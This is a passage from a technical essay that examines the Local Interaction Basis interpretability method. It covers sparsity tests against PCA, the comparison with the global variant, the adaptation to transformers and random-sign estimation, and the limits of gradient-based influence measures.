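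So for nonlinear networks, LIB's basis remains a guess, and it takes experiments to find out whether that basis makes a trained network's interactions sparser. Bushnaq and colleagues took the idea of stacking the Jacobians from higher-order SVD, which extends the singular value decomposition to arrays with more than two dimensions. Here the three dimensions are data points, outputs and inputs.

### Does the second rotation make interactions sparser?

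Bushnaq and colleagues' main test compares LIB with PCA. Since LIB begins with a PCA, any difference comes from the second transformation. In each basis, they delete edges between features in neighbouring layers, starting with the weakest, and search for the smallest number of edges that keeps the network's accuracy above a threshold. To delete an edge, they compute the receiving feature with the sending feature set to zero, while every other receiving feature still gets the sending feature's original value.

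They ran the test on the five modular addition networks and on five image classifiers, also trained from different random starting points. The classifiers sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes and have two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons.

| Network | Accuracy to maintain | Part of the network | Runs in which LIB needs fewer edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | within 0.1 percentage points of the original | every pair of neighbouring layers | 5 of 5 |
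| Modular addition | above 99.9% | attention layer | 5 of 5 |
| Modular addition | above 99.9% | MLP | 3 of 5 |

The image classifiers give the clearest result. In the one Bushnaq and colleagues describe in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers are enough, although the two hidden layers have 3,600 possible edges between them. One chain of strong edges runs through the whole network, linking a single feature in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. The last of these features separates them nearly as well as the network's full output does, with an AUROC of 0.932 compared with 0.946 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). PCA spreads the distinction between animals and vehicles over several directions.

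The animal–vehicle label explains only 54 percent of this feature's variance, so Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether the network uses the feature to distinguish animals from vehicles. They replaced its value on each image with its average for the correct category, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This shows that later layers use the feature as expected, though some rise is unsurprising because the replacement gives the network information about the true label.

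The theorem predicts a one-to-one chain of this kind for a linear network, and these classifiers may be close to linear. They get 46.6 to 48.4 percent of test images right, while logistic regression on the pixels, which is linear up to its final softmax, gets about 41 percent. LIB may therefore do best on a test where its proof nearly applies. The MLP of the modular addition network is a harder case because the task depends on multiplying quantities together, and LIB wins 3 out of 5 comparisons there, which is no better than chance.

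The edge counts also don't separate the effect of the second rotation from that of the rescaling that follows it. An edge's strength measures how much the sending feature changes the receiving one, whether or not later layers use the receiving feature. Strong edges can therefore lead to PCA features that have no effect on later layers. The test deletes weak edges first, so it counts these useless edges as necessary. LIB shrinks or drops such features, which would lower its count even if its axes were no better than PCA's. Comparing LIB with PCA directions rescaled by their influence would show how much the rotation contributes.

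The new axes also did not make individual features much purer. In modular addition, a pure feature is a sinusoid of one frequency in the two input numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many of the top ten features in each layer have more than 90 percent of their variance explained by one such sinusoid. Across the five networks, the total is 74 for LIB and 68 for PCA, but LIB's whole lead comes from one network, where it has 13 and PCA has 5. In the other four, PCA has 63 and LIB has 61.

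On language models, LIB's advantage is smaller and less consistent. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later paper, trains for sparse interactions directly. It learns two dictionaries of features, one for an MLP layer's inputs and one for its outputs, with a penalty that favours a sparse Jacobian between them. In a layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model, the resulting Jacobians are much sparser than those between ordinary learned dictionaries, and they don't merely have smaller entries. These dictionaries can hold more features than the layer has dimensions, which LIB doesn't allow, so the result doesn't show that a rotation could make the interactions as sparse.

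### The next layer or the final layer

The global interaction basis (GIB), the earlier variant that measures influence on the final layer, averages the squared derivatives of the *whole* path from a layer to the output. For a layer two steps from the end, with Jacobians $A_1(x)$ and then $A_2(x)$, the two methods use

$$N_{\text{GIB}} = \mathbb{E}\left[A_1^T A_2^T A_2 A_1\right], \qquad N_{\text{LIB}} = \mathbb{E}\left[A_1^T\, \mathbb{E}\left[A_2^T A_2\right] A_1\right].$$

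LIB averages the second step over all the data before combining it with the first. Botev and colleagues describe both this option and an exact method, which carries a separate set of vectors back for every data point and every output. The exact method is practical when there are few outputs. For networks with many outputs, they "simply pass the expected matrix through the network". Bushnaq and colleagues also cite computational demands as their reason for concentrating on LIB.

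The two methods agree if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are statistically independent over the data. Write $a_{kj}$ for the entries of $A_1$ and $s_{kk'}$ for those of $A_2^TA_2$. Each entry of $N_{\text{GIB}}$ is a sum of averages that independence splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_{kj}\,s_{kk'}\,a_{k'j'}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[a_{kj}\,a_{k'j'}\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[s_{kk'}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the corresponding term of $N_{\text{LIB}}$. For a deeper network, the same argument works one layer at a time, provided each layer's Jacobian is independent of all the later ones taken together. This adds another assumption about separate averages to those behind the Hessian approximation. It holds trivially if either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is constant, so the two methods agree exactly in linear networks.

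It fails if a network uses different paths on different inputs. Let $a$ be 1 or −1 and let a switch $s$ be on for half the inputs, independently of $a$. The next layer's neuron $b$ copies $a$ when the switch is on and is 0 otherwise. The output $c$ copies $b$ when the switch is off and is 0 otherwise. (With $s = \pm1$, ReLUs can implement this as $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+3s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3s)$ and $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-3s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3s)$, with $s$ passed along unchanged.) The value of $a$ never reaches the output, because one of the two links is always inactive. The derivative of $c$ with respect to $a$ is therefore 0 on every input, so GIB gives $a$ an influence of 0. But each link is active on half the inputs, so LIB gives $a$ an influence of ½ × ½ = ¼.

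GIB is right about this network, but it can be wrong about another with the same slopes. Let $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - b)$. When $a$ is 1, the first link has a nonzero slope and the second has zero slope; when $a$ is −1, the reverse is true. GIB again gives 0 and LIB gives ¼. But $c$ is 0 when $a = 1$ and ½ when $a = -1$, so GIB would drop $a$ even though it completely determines the output.

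LIB can also underestimate influence. If the two links are live on the *same* half of the inputs, GIB gives ½ but LIB still gives ¼. The gap grows with every layer. If all five links in a chain are live on the same 1 percent of inputs, a neuron of variance 1 at the start of the chain has an influence of 0.01 under GIB and $10^{-10}$ under LIB. A rarely used mechanism that runs through many layers would therefore rank very low in LIB's early layers.

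Bushnaq and colleagues found little difference in practice. For one modular addition network, keeping the accuracy above 99.9 percent took the following numbers of edges:

| Basis | Edges across the attention layer | Edges across the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GIB | 131 | 82 |
| LIB | 133 | 82 |

They describe the features as very similar though not identical, and report similar results for the smaller of their two language models, TinyStories-1M.

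The modular addition figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two methods can hardly differ in this network. The map from the layer after the MLP to the output is fixed and linear, so its Jacobian is the same on every input. By the derivation above, LIB and GIB should then find the same basis just before and after the MLP, apart from any effect of directions dropped for lack of variance. This explains the equal counts of 82. The methods can differ only at the layer before attention, where the comparison is between 131 and 133 edges in a single network.

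## Computing the basis for a transformer

The description so far assumes that each layer depends only on the one before it and that each input goes through the network by itself. Neither holds in a transformer, because information can bypass components and attention lets the activations at one token affect those at later tokens. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues derive most of their expressions only for fully connected networks and state, without showing it, that these generalize to transformers. The LIB paper gives the transformer version that they ran.

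### Turning the transformer into a chain

A transformer keeps a running vector at each token, called the residual stream. Each attention layer and MLP reads the stream and adds its output back. Take a stream with two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and an MLP with a single neuron, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, whose value it adds to $b$. The stream is then $(a,\ b + h)$. The neuron alone can't serve as a LIB layer, because $a$ and the old $b$ reach the next layer without passing through it.

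Bushnaq and colleagues therefore join the stream and the component's activations into one vector, here $(a, b, h)$. They call this a "causal cut": every path from the input to the output passes through it, so it fully determines the next layer. The network still computes the same function. In the example, the Jacobian from this layer to the next is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

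The 1 in the top left corner means that the residual stream passes $a$ along unchanged. Because of such entries, LIB can keep a direction that no component uses until several blocks later, even though it uses only the Jacobian to the next layer.

Joining the vectors also creates directions with no influence. Raising $b$ and lowering $h$ by the same amount makes no difference once the network has added them. In the modular addition transformer, the stream has 128 dimensions and the MLP has 512 neurons, so a layer placed right after the ReLUs would have 640 coordinates. At most 128 independent combinations of these can affect the stream that follows. Because that step is linear, LIB would find the same features in this layer as in the next one, and no separate features for the 512 neurons.

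### Layer normalization

GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, the two language models in the LIB paper, also use layer normalization. At each token, this subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. (The mean and standard deviation are over the coordinates of one vector, not over the data.) Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so a change of basis can absorb it, but the division is not. For a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ coordinates and mean zero, the variance is $v = \frac1d\sum_j x_j^2$, the output is $y_i = x_i/\sqrt v$, and

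$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt v}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right).$$

GPT2-small has $d = 768$, and the outputs are typically around 1 in size, so the off-diagonal entries are about 1/768 as large as the diagonal ones. But there are 589,056 of them, and hardly any are zero. In a graph of interactions, nearly every feature would connect to every other, making it harder to pick out groups of features that work together.

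All these connections run through the single number $v$, so Bushnaq and colleagues split the operation into two layers. The first computes $v$ and appends it to the stream, and the second does the division. In the original coordinates, each layer needs 768 edges that link a coordinate to itself and 768 that enter or leave $v$, for a total of 3,072 edges instead of 589,824. Bushnaq and colleagues keep $v$ as a fixed coordinate outside the LIB transformation, since a rotation that mixed it with other coordinates would spread the connections out again.

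In GPT2-small, the layer-norm edges were mostly one-to-one, apart from those into and out of $v$. The strongest edge into $v$ came from a feature that marks the first token of a text, where GPT-2's activation vector is unusually long. The split makes the graph longer, since each transformer block now has six sets of edges, four of them for layer normalization.

### One basis for all token positions

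LIB uses the same transformation at every token position. It computes the activation Gram matrix $G$ over all positions, so $n$ texts of $T$ tokens supply $nT$ activation vectors. Differences between positions therefore count as variance. For example, a coordinate that is 100 at the first of 1,024 tokens and 0 at the rest has a variance of about 9.8, even if it is the same in every text.

The Jacobian Gram matrix is more complicated, because a change at token $t$ can affect the next layer at $t$ and at every later token $s$. Bushnaq and colleagues sum over all pairs:

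$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_x\sum_{s,t=1}^{T}\sum_i \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,\text{next}}_{i,s}}{\partial \tilde f_{j,t}}\,\frac{\partial \hat f^{\,\text{next}}_{i,s}}{\partial \tilde f_{j',t}}.$$

The sum has $T^2$ pairs of positions but is divided by $T$, so influence is the total squared effect of a small change at one token over all output positions. A direction that affects ten output positions counts ten times as much as one that affects a single position, if the effect at each position is equally strong.

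Changing one token at a time gives misleading results when a feature stays the same throughout a text. Suppose an attention head averages a coordinate over 100 tokens. The derivative with respect to each token is 1/100, so the squared derivatives add up to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. This is correct if the coordinate varies independently from token to token, because the average of 100 independent values with variance 1 has variance 0.01. But if the coordinate records what language the text is in, all 100 values are equal and their average has variance 1. $M$ then understates the effect by a factor of 100. Whitening doesn't fix this, because it only removes correlations between coordinates at the same token.

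The formula for edge strengths avoids this problem by adding the contributions of all input positions before squaring. A feature can therefore have low influence but a strong outgoing edge.

### Random signs instead of a sum over positions

Computing $M$ exactly would take a very large amount of compute. With automatic differentiation, a single backward pass gives the derivatives of only one number with respect to all of a layer's inputs. If the next layer has 768 features and a text has 1,024 tokens, this requires 786,432 backward passes for each layer and each text.

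Bushnaq and colleagues borrow a shortcut from lattice quantum chromodynamics, the numerical study of quarks and gluons on a grid. Dong and Liu, in *Stochastic Estimation with Z2 Noise*, introduced it to estimate inverses of matrices with a million rows. It works here because $M$ needs only a sum over output positions, not the individual terms. Fix a text, an output feature $i$ and an input position $t$, and write $a_s$ and $b_s$ for the derivatives of $\hat f^{\,\text{next}}_{i,s}$ with respect to coordinates $j$ and $j'$. Give each output position an independent random sign $\phi_s$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The product $\phi_s\phi_{s'}$ is always 1 when $s = s'$ and averages 0 otherwise, so

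$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_s \phi_s a_s\Big)\Big(\sum_{s'} \phi_{s'} b_{s'}\Big)\right] = \sum_{s,s'}\mathbb{E}[\phi_s\phi_{s'}]\,a_s b_{s'} = \sum_s a_s b_s.$$

Both brackets on the left are derivatives of the same scalar, $\sum_s \phi_s \hat f^{\,\text{next}}_{i,s}$, so one backward pass computes both. With $R$ random sign vectors per text, the amount of computation falls from order $T^2$ to order $RT$.

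Suppose a text has two tokens, and a change at the first token affects the output at the first token with derivative 3 and at the second with derivative 2. The exact sum of squares is 9 + 4 = 13. The estimate is $(3+2)^2 = 25$ if the two signs agree and $(3-2)^2 = 1$ if they differ. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages 13. A single estimate is always off by 12, but LIB draws new signs for every text. Over 500 texts with these same derivatives, the typical error of the average would be $12/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.54$, or about 4 percent.

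The error comes entirely from the cross term, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. In an MLP, a change at one token affects only that token's output, so there is no cross term. Squaring removes the random sign, so one vector of random signs gives $M$ exactly. Gaussian random numbers would not, because their squares aren't always 1. *Padé*, a later paper on estimating determinants, cites a lattice calculation in which random signs gave a standard deviation 1.54 times smaller than Gaussian noise did.

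Bushnaq and colleagues use the same shortcut for edge strengths, and say without qualification that one vector gives an exact result for MLP layers. By their formulas, this is true only for the basis. An edge's strength combines the input positions before squaring, so the estimate again includes cross terms. If an MLP feature contributes 3 to an output at the first token and 2 at the second, the estimate is again 25 or 1 instead of 13.

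For attention layers, they found that the error from using one random vector was typically small compared with the error from having a limited number of texts, and they used $R = 1$ throughout. Extra computation does more good when it goes into extra texts. Let $\sigma_x^2$ be the variance of the exact quantity between texts and $\sigma_\phi^2$ the variance that one set of signs adds. If the budget allows $B = nR$ backward passes per output feature, the variance of the final estimate is

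$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_x^2 + \frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{R}\right) = \frac{R\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\phi^2}{B},$$

which is smallest at $R = 1$. A new text comes with new signs and so reduces both kinds of error, while new signs on an old text reduce only one.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried random signs for the sum over output features, $i$. The errors were large even with as many random vectors as features, when the exact sum takes no more computation. MLP layers are also subject to these errors, because one change usually affects many output features at once and every pair of them adds a cross term. They therefore kept the exact sum over features, which takes 768 backward passes per text in the example above.

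### The pseudocode and the public code

The pseudocode in the LIB paper collects the means and uncentred products of activations together and centres the matrix afterwards, so computing $G$ takes one pass through the data instead of the two that a literal reading of the formulas would require. It also differentiates with respect to the original activations and converts the resulting matrix to whitened coordinates at the end, which gives $M$ without rebuilding the network in the new basis. The pseudocode sums over all positions exactly, while the full code can optionally use random signs instead.

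The public code also has settings that the paper doesn't use. The documentation of *rib (LIB)* lists two formulas for edges besides the four for the basis, and describes three combinations as sensible. The paper's method corresponds to the "jacobian" basis with "squared" edges. Another basis also works with squared edges, but the developers warn that its influences are "technically wrong" and that it produces stray edges. The third combination is an older approach with its own "functional" edges. The code stores mean squared edge strengths, while the paper's text defines them with a square root, so an edge of 0.1 in the paper's units is 0.01 in the code's.

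### How much data is enough?

Even with random signs, $M$ gets far less data than $G$ in GPT2-small:

| Model | Data for $G$ | Data for $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 50,000 sequences (51 million tokens) | 500 sequences (512,000 tokens) |
| TinyStories-1M | 99% of the TinyStories dataset | 50,000 sequences (10 million tokens) |

For GPT2-small, computing $M$ took about 24 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. One forward pass through the model yields the activations of every layer, so 50,000 forward passes are enough for all the $G$ matrices. Computing $M$ takes 768 backward passes for each of 500 sequences, or 384,000 passes per layer, although each pass goes through only that layer. The computation also has to proceed from the last layer to the first, because each layer needs the finished features of the next.

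A small sample does the most damage where two influences are nearly equal. Suppose that the true $M$ for two directions is diagonal, with entries 1.02 and 1.00, and that sampling error adds 0.01 off the diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors turn by 22.5 degrees, since the angle $\theta$ satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.01/0.02 = 1$. About 15 percent of each estimated feature's squared weight then comes from the other feature. If the influences had been 2 and 1, the same error would have turned the eigenvectors by only 0.6 degrees. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the turn to 5 degrees would take about 32 times as much data.

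With hundreds of directions, near-ties in influence are hard to avoid. If 768 influences were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, neighbours would differ by only 0.9 percent. The span of a large group of features may be accurate even when the individual axes within it are not, but LIB offers the individual axes for interpretation. The theory paper concludes that usually only the sign of each axis is arbitrary. This describes the exact matrix better than an estimate from 500 sequences.

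The token count also overstates the size of the sample. The 1,024 tokens of a sequence share a topic, style and language, so for features that depend on these, there are closer to 500 independent observations than 512,000. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the larger sample used for TinyStories-1M may be one reason LIB did better on it than on GPT2-small. They did not try more data on GPT2-small because even a similar improvement would have fallen short of what they wanted from the method. Computing the basis separately on two halves of the existing data would test for this with less compute, since features that reflect only sampling error would differ between the halves.

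## What first derivatives at the data points miss

Even with unlimited data, the Jacobian Gram matrix $M$ would contain only first derivatives, and only at the activation vectors that occur in the data. For an eigenvector $\mathbf v$ of $M$, the influence is

$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert J(x)\,\mathbf{v}\rVert^2\right],$$

which describes the response to very small steps. But whitened coordinates have variance one, so the steps from one input to another are typically about 1 in size, which isn't small. LIB therefore relies on a linearization premise: the response to tiny steps at the data points is a good guide to the response to changes of the size that actually occur.

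This is weaker than assuming that layers are linear. Suppose a whitened coordinate $x$ has a standard normal distribution and the next layer computes $y = x^2$. The derivative, $2x$, averages to zero, but $M$ averages its square, so the influence is $\mathbb{E}[4x^2] = 4$. This overestimates the variance of $y$, which is 2, but LIB still correctly keeps $x$. For a linear layer, the influence equals the variance, as in the theorem on deep linear networks.

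### Two examples where the premise fails

Let $x$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $y = \tanh(5x)$. The output is 0.9999 or −0.9999, and $x$ determines it completely. The derivative at both data points is only

$$5\left(1 - \tanh^2 5\right) \approx 0.0009,$$

so $\lambda \approx 8 \times 10^{-7}$. LIB then scales the coordinate by $\sqrt\lambda$, which leaves a feature with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The damage also spreads backwards. The previous layer's influence is measured on this tiny feature, so whatever determines $x$ there will look unimportant too.

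First derivatives can also overstate a coordinate's influence. Let $x$ be standard normal and $y = 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and its variance is 0.00005. But the derivative is $10\cos(1000x)$, whose mean square is 50, so LIB would rank $x$ above a coordinate that the next layer copies, which has an influence of 1.

In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar dependence on scale for weights. Their example is a loss of $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with a small constant $c$. If $c = 0.01$, the second derivative at zero predicts a loss of $10^{-6}$ at $w = 0.1$, but the actual loss is about $10^{-4}$. Their loss tolerance allows for this in the weights and can also set LIB's cut-offs, but the influences still come from derivatives, which correspond to a tolerance of zero.

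### A bound for Gaussian activations

The sine example is the less dangerous of the two, because LIB only keeps a direction it could have dropped. If the activations are Gaussian and dropped directions are averaged over, this is the only possible error, because the variance of a function of a standard normal variable is at most its mean squared derivative (the Poincaré inequality).

To see why, write $y$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, $y = \sum_k c_k h_k(x)$. These are polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, uncorrelated with one another for normal $x$ and scaled to have mean square one. The derivative of $h_k$ is $\sqrt k\,h_{k-1}$, so

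$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_{k\ge1} c_k^2, \qquad \lambda = \sum_{k\ge1} k\,c_k^2.$$

In the Hermite expansion of $y$, the squared coefficient of the degree-$k$ term counts $k$ times in the influence and once in the variance, so the two are equal only if $y$ is linear. For $x^2 = 1 + \sqrt2\,h_2$, the influence is 4 and the variance is 2. The sine oscillates so fast that its influence is a million times its variance.

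Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, proved the version that LIB needs, with many inputs and many outputs. Let $F$ be the map from a layer's $d$ whitened activations $\tilde{\mathbf f}$ to the next layer's features, and let $P$ keep the $r$ most influential directions. If the activations are Gaussian and $F$ is smooth, then

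$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert F(\tilde{\mathbf f}) - \mathbb{E}\left[F(\tilde{\mathbf f})\mid P\tilde{\mathbf f}\right]\right\rVert^2 \le \lambda_{r+1} + \dots + \lambda_d.$$

The inner expectation is the average of $F$ over all inputs that agree on the kept directions. It is the best prediction of the next layer from those directions alone, and its mean squared error is at most the sum of the dropped influences. (The theorem asks for a continuous derivative, which ReLU doesn't have at zero, but the Gaussian inequality extends to functions with such kinks.)

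Zahm and colleagues also compare the bound from influences with one for PCA. If the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the activations, dropping principal components adds an error of at most $L^2$ times their variance. The bound from influences is never larger than this. For the two neurons with variances 4 and 1 and outputs $f_1 + 2f_2$ and $0.5f_1 - f_2$, $L^2$ is 5.53. The bound for dropping the second principal component is then 5.53, and the actual error found earlier was 5. For the less influential LIB feature, both are 2. In general, though, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

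Nor does a high influence show that a direction matters. Zahm and colleagues stress that quickly falling influences are sufficient for a good low-dimensional description but not necessary. They give a family of examples in which minimizing the bound picks the *worst* directions. Here is one member of it, with two independent standard normal coordinates:

$$y = \sin(x_1) + 0.1\sin(100x_2).$$

| Coordinate | Influence | Variance lost by dropping it |
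|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| $x_2$ | 50 | 0.005 |

Someone who could keep only one coordinate and followed the influences would keep $x_2$, and would lose 99 percent of the variance of $y$.

A single MLP layer can't easily behave like this, because each ReLU neuron adds at most one kink along a straight line. The MLP in the modular addition network has 512 neurons, so it can produce at most 512 kinks, while $\sin(1000x)$ turns about 1,900 times between −3 and 3. The number of kinks can multiply across layers, so the global interaction basis, which uses derivatives of the final layer, is more exposed to this problem than LIB.

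### Averaging over a direction or fixing it

The bound applies to averaging over the dropped directions, but LIB fixes them at their means. Zahm and colleagues point out that this is generally not the best choice. For $y = x^2$, predicting the average output, 1, gives a mean squared error of 2, whereas fixing $x$ at 0 predicts 0 and gives an error of 3.

The gap can be very large when many directions are dropped. Suppose there are ten independent standard normal coordinates, and let $y$ be their distance from the origin, capped at 1. The derivative of $y$ is nonzero only within distance 1 of the origin, where just 0.017 percent of inputs fall, so the ten influences add up to 0.00017. Averaging over the coordinates causes almost no error, because $y$ is almost always 1. But fixing all ten at their means gives $y = 0$, which is wrong for almost every input. The mean activation vector can be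 far from any real one, and derivatives at the data points give no information about how the network behaves there.

### Clustered activations

Whitening gives the activations the covariance of a standard Gaussian but doesn't make their distribution Gaussian. In the tanh example, $x$ already has mean 0 and variance 1, and the influence is still about a million times too small.

*Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) generalizes the inequality by multiplying the mean squared derivative by a constant that depends on the distribution. For standard Gaussian inputs and linear features, the constant is 1. For separated clusters it can be very large, because a function can be nearly flat inside each cluster and still change a lot between them, and if $x$ takes exactly two values, no finite constant works.

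Adding some noise around the two values shows how wide the clusters must be before the derivatives register the change. These are the results for $\tanh(5x)$, with each influence multiplied by the variance of $x$ to account for whitening:

| Distribution of $x$ | Influence | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ±1 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 |
| ±1 plus normal noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.000006 | 1.00 |
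| ±1 plus normal noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.0014 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | 2.6 | 0.84 |

Every row uses the same function. When the inputs are normally distributed, enough of them fall on the steep part near zero that the influence exceeds the variance, as the theorem guarantees. Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold for many non-Gaussian distributions. They may well be right, but a bound with a constant of 100,000 would be little use for deciding what to drop.

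Yes-or-no features, which are among those interpreters most want to find, naturally produce clusters. Clustering hides a feature from LIB only if the next layer is also flat at the clusters. In the two-neuron example from the first section, $q$ is 3 or −3 and feeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, which is flat at −3 but not at 3. The influence is 4.5 and the variance of the output is 2.25, so LIB overestimates the feature's effect rather than missing it. In GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the first-token feature, which is roughly yes-or-no, comes first in LIB's ranking.

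Deleting features is a more direct test because it changes each feature by its full distance from the mean. Bushnaq and colleagues found that LIB tended to need slightly fewer features than PCA to keep the five modular addition networks above 99.9 percent accuracy, although the difference depended heavily on the random seed. If using derivatives had led LIB to badly underestimate an important direction in these networks, it would probably have needed more features. The test is much weaker evidence about language models, where attention patterns and normalization are more complicated.

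### Saturated attention

The tanh example is also an example of attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and their scores differ by $10x$, the weights are $\sigma(10x)$ and $1 - \sigma(10x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the head copies the value 1 from the first token and −1 from the second, its output is

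$$2\sigma(10x) - 1 = \tanh(5x).$$

When $x = \pm1$, the softmax is *saturated*, meaning nearly all the weight is on one token and a small change in the scores barely changes the weights.

A commenter on Apollo Research's summary on the forum LessWrong suggested this as a possible reason for LIB's poor results on language models. The commenter had considered a similar method but dropped it because they expected gradients to miss whatever passes through a saturated softmax. Another participant doubted that this was the cause, saying that evaluating gradients along an entire path from a baseline "gave qualitatively similar results". The reply doesn't include numbers or specify the baseline or the models.

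The same participant argued that saturation limits how much information can get through. If two nodes are always connected through a saturated softmax, at most one bit can pass between them, though that bit may be very important. In the example, that bit is the sign of $x$. But a head that picks one of 1,024 tokens can convey more, up to 10 bits.

When a head's attention saturates, LIB would underrate directions that matter only for choosing which token to copy from. Derivatives with respect to the copied information are still accurate, because the head's output is linear in that information for fixed attention weights.

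### Gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoid saturation because their path starts from a baseline outside the flat region. With a baseline of 0 for $x$, the formula gives

$$x\int_0^1 5\left(1 - \tanh^2(5\alpha x)\right)d\alpha = \tanh(5x),$$

which is the whole output. At $x = 1$, the derivative along the path is:

| Position $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
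| Derivative | 5 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 0.0009 |

Nearly all the change happens in the first half of the path, but LIB measures the derivative only at the end. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same pattern in an image classifier. As an image fades in from the baseline, the output for the correct class rises early and is nearly flat by the time the full image appears.

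One could compute an influence from this by averaging the derivative along the path, squaring the result and then averaging over the data. For the tanh example, that gives 1.00, the same as the variance of the output. Squaring before averaging along the path gives 3.3. Either method would rank $x$ correctly.

The published method uses path integrals only for the edges of the interaction graph, at the suggestion of Kaarel Hänni, one of the developers. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues explain the choice of edge formula in a separate post, *Interpretability*. They start from Friedman's theorem that any attribution method with four desirable properties must integrate along some path, and argue that only the straight path gives consistent results when the coordinates change.

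However, the path integral helps less in ReLU layers than the tanh example suggests. Because the path also scales the constant coordinate that carries the biases, scaling a ReLU layer's input by $\alpha$ scales its output by $\alpha$, so the derivative is the same all along the path. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore save computation in MLP layers by evaluating the derivative at the data point instead of integrating. They do the same for GELU, where it is an approximation.

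To see what this can miss, replace tanh with a ramp made of two ReLU neurons, where $c$ is the constant coordinate:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(5x + c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(5x - c) - c.$$

At $c = 1$, the output is 1 for $x = 1$ and −1 for $x = -1$. Both neurons are on in the first case and off in the second, so the derivative with respect to $x$ is zero at every data point, and LIB drops $x$. Integrating along the path from zero doesn't change this, because each neuron stays on or off the whole way. The formula instead attributes the output to the constant, with a value of 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. These attributions add up correctly, but they assign all the variation in the output to a coordinate that doesn't vary. A path that holds the constant at 1 and scales only $x$ would attribute the full output to $x$.

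If the test in the LessWrong reply used the same kind of path as the edges, it could not have changed anything in a ReLU layer and would have changed little in a GELU layer. Similar results would then be evidence about attention and layer normalization, but not about MLPs.

### How well Jacobians describe language models

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of Jacobian by testing whether each could reproduce a model's output on a given text. The test used open language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Golden took the Jacobian of the output vector with respect to each input token's embedding (the vector that represents the token), multiplied it by that embedding, and summed the results.

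The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output, while that of a *detached* Jacobian had a relative error below $10^{-13}$. Golden computes the detached Jacobian by treating the attention weights, the denominators in the normalization layers, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function as constants during differentiation. For example, the activation function Swish is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which equals 0.73 at $x = 1$. Its ordinary derivative there is 0.93, which gives the wrong output when multiplied by $x$. With $\sigma(x)$ held constant at 0.73, the derivative is 0.73 and the product is exact.

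The failure of the ordinary Jacobian shows that these models are far from linear, but it isn't direct evidence against LIB, which never multiplies a Jacobian by the activations to reconstruct an output. For $y = x^2$, the derivative times $x$ is $2x^2$, twice the correct value, yet the derivative is still a good measure of sensitivity. For a normalization layer, the ordinary Jacobian times the (centred) input is exactly zero, because making a vector 1 percent longer doesn't change its normalized version. Golden's comparison also runs from the input embeddings through every layer to the output, whereas LIB's Jacobians each cross only one attention or MLP layer, or part of a normalization layer.

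Switching LIB to detached Jacobians wouldn't solve this either, because they freeze the attention weights. They account for what the head copies, but not for how the input determines the attention weights. In the two-token attention example, $x$ affects only those weights, so the detached derivative with respect to $x$ is exactly zero, compared with 0.0009 for the ordinary derivative.

Golden's singular vectors are closer to what LIB is meant to find. For any one text, a few singular vectors of the detached Jacobian account for most of the computation, and some of them correspond to recognizable words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input-side vectors of Llama 3.2 3B include "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens with no clear connection to the text. The output-side vectors include plausible next words such as "most" and "first". But each detached Jacobian is accurate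 only at the exact input for which Golden computed it. Another text has different matrices, whereas LIB has to find one set of axes for all texts.

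## What averages of products cannot tell apart

LIB reduces a layer's behaviour on the whole dataset to two matrices of averaged products (second moments), $G$ and $M$. It assumes that these matrices contain enough information to determine the features.

The method averages products of activations in one matrix and products of Jacobians in another, so shuffling which Jacobian goes with which activation vector would change neither matrix. The matrices also don't show how often a feature is active, since large values on a few inputs can give the same variance as small values on all of them.

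### Two features that LIB cannot separate

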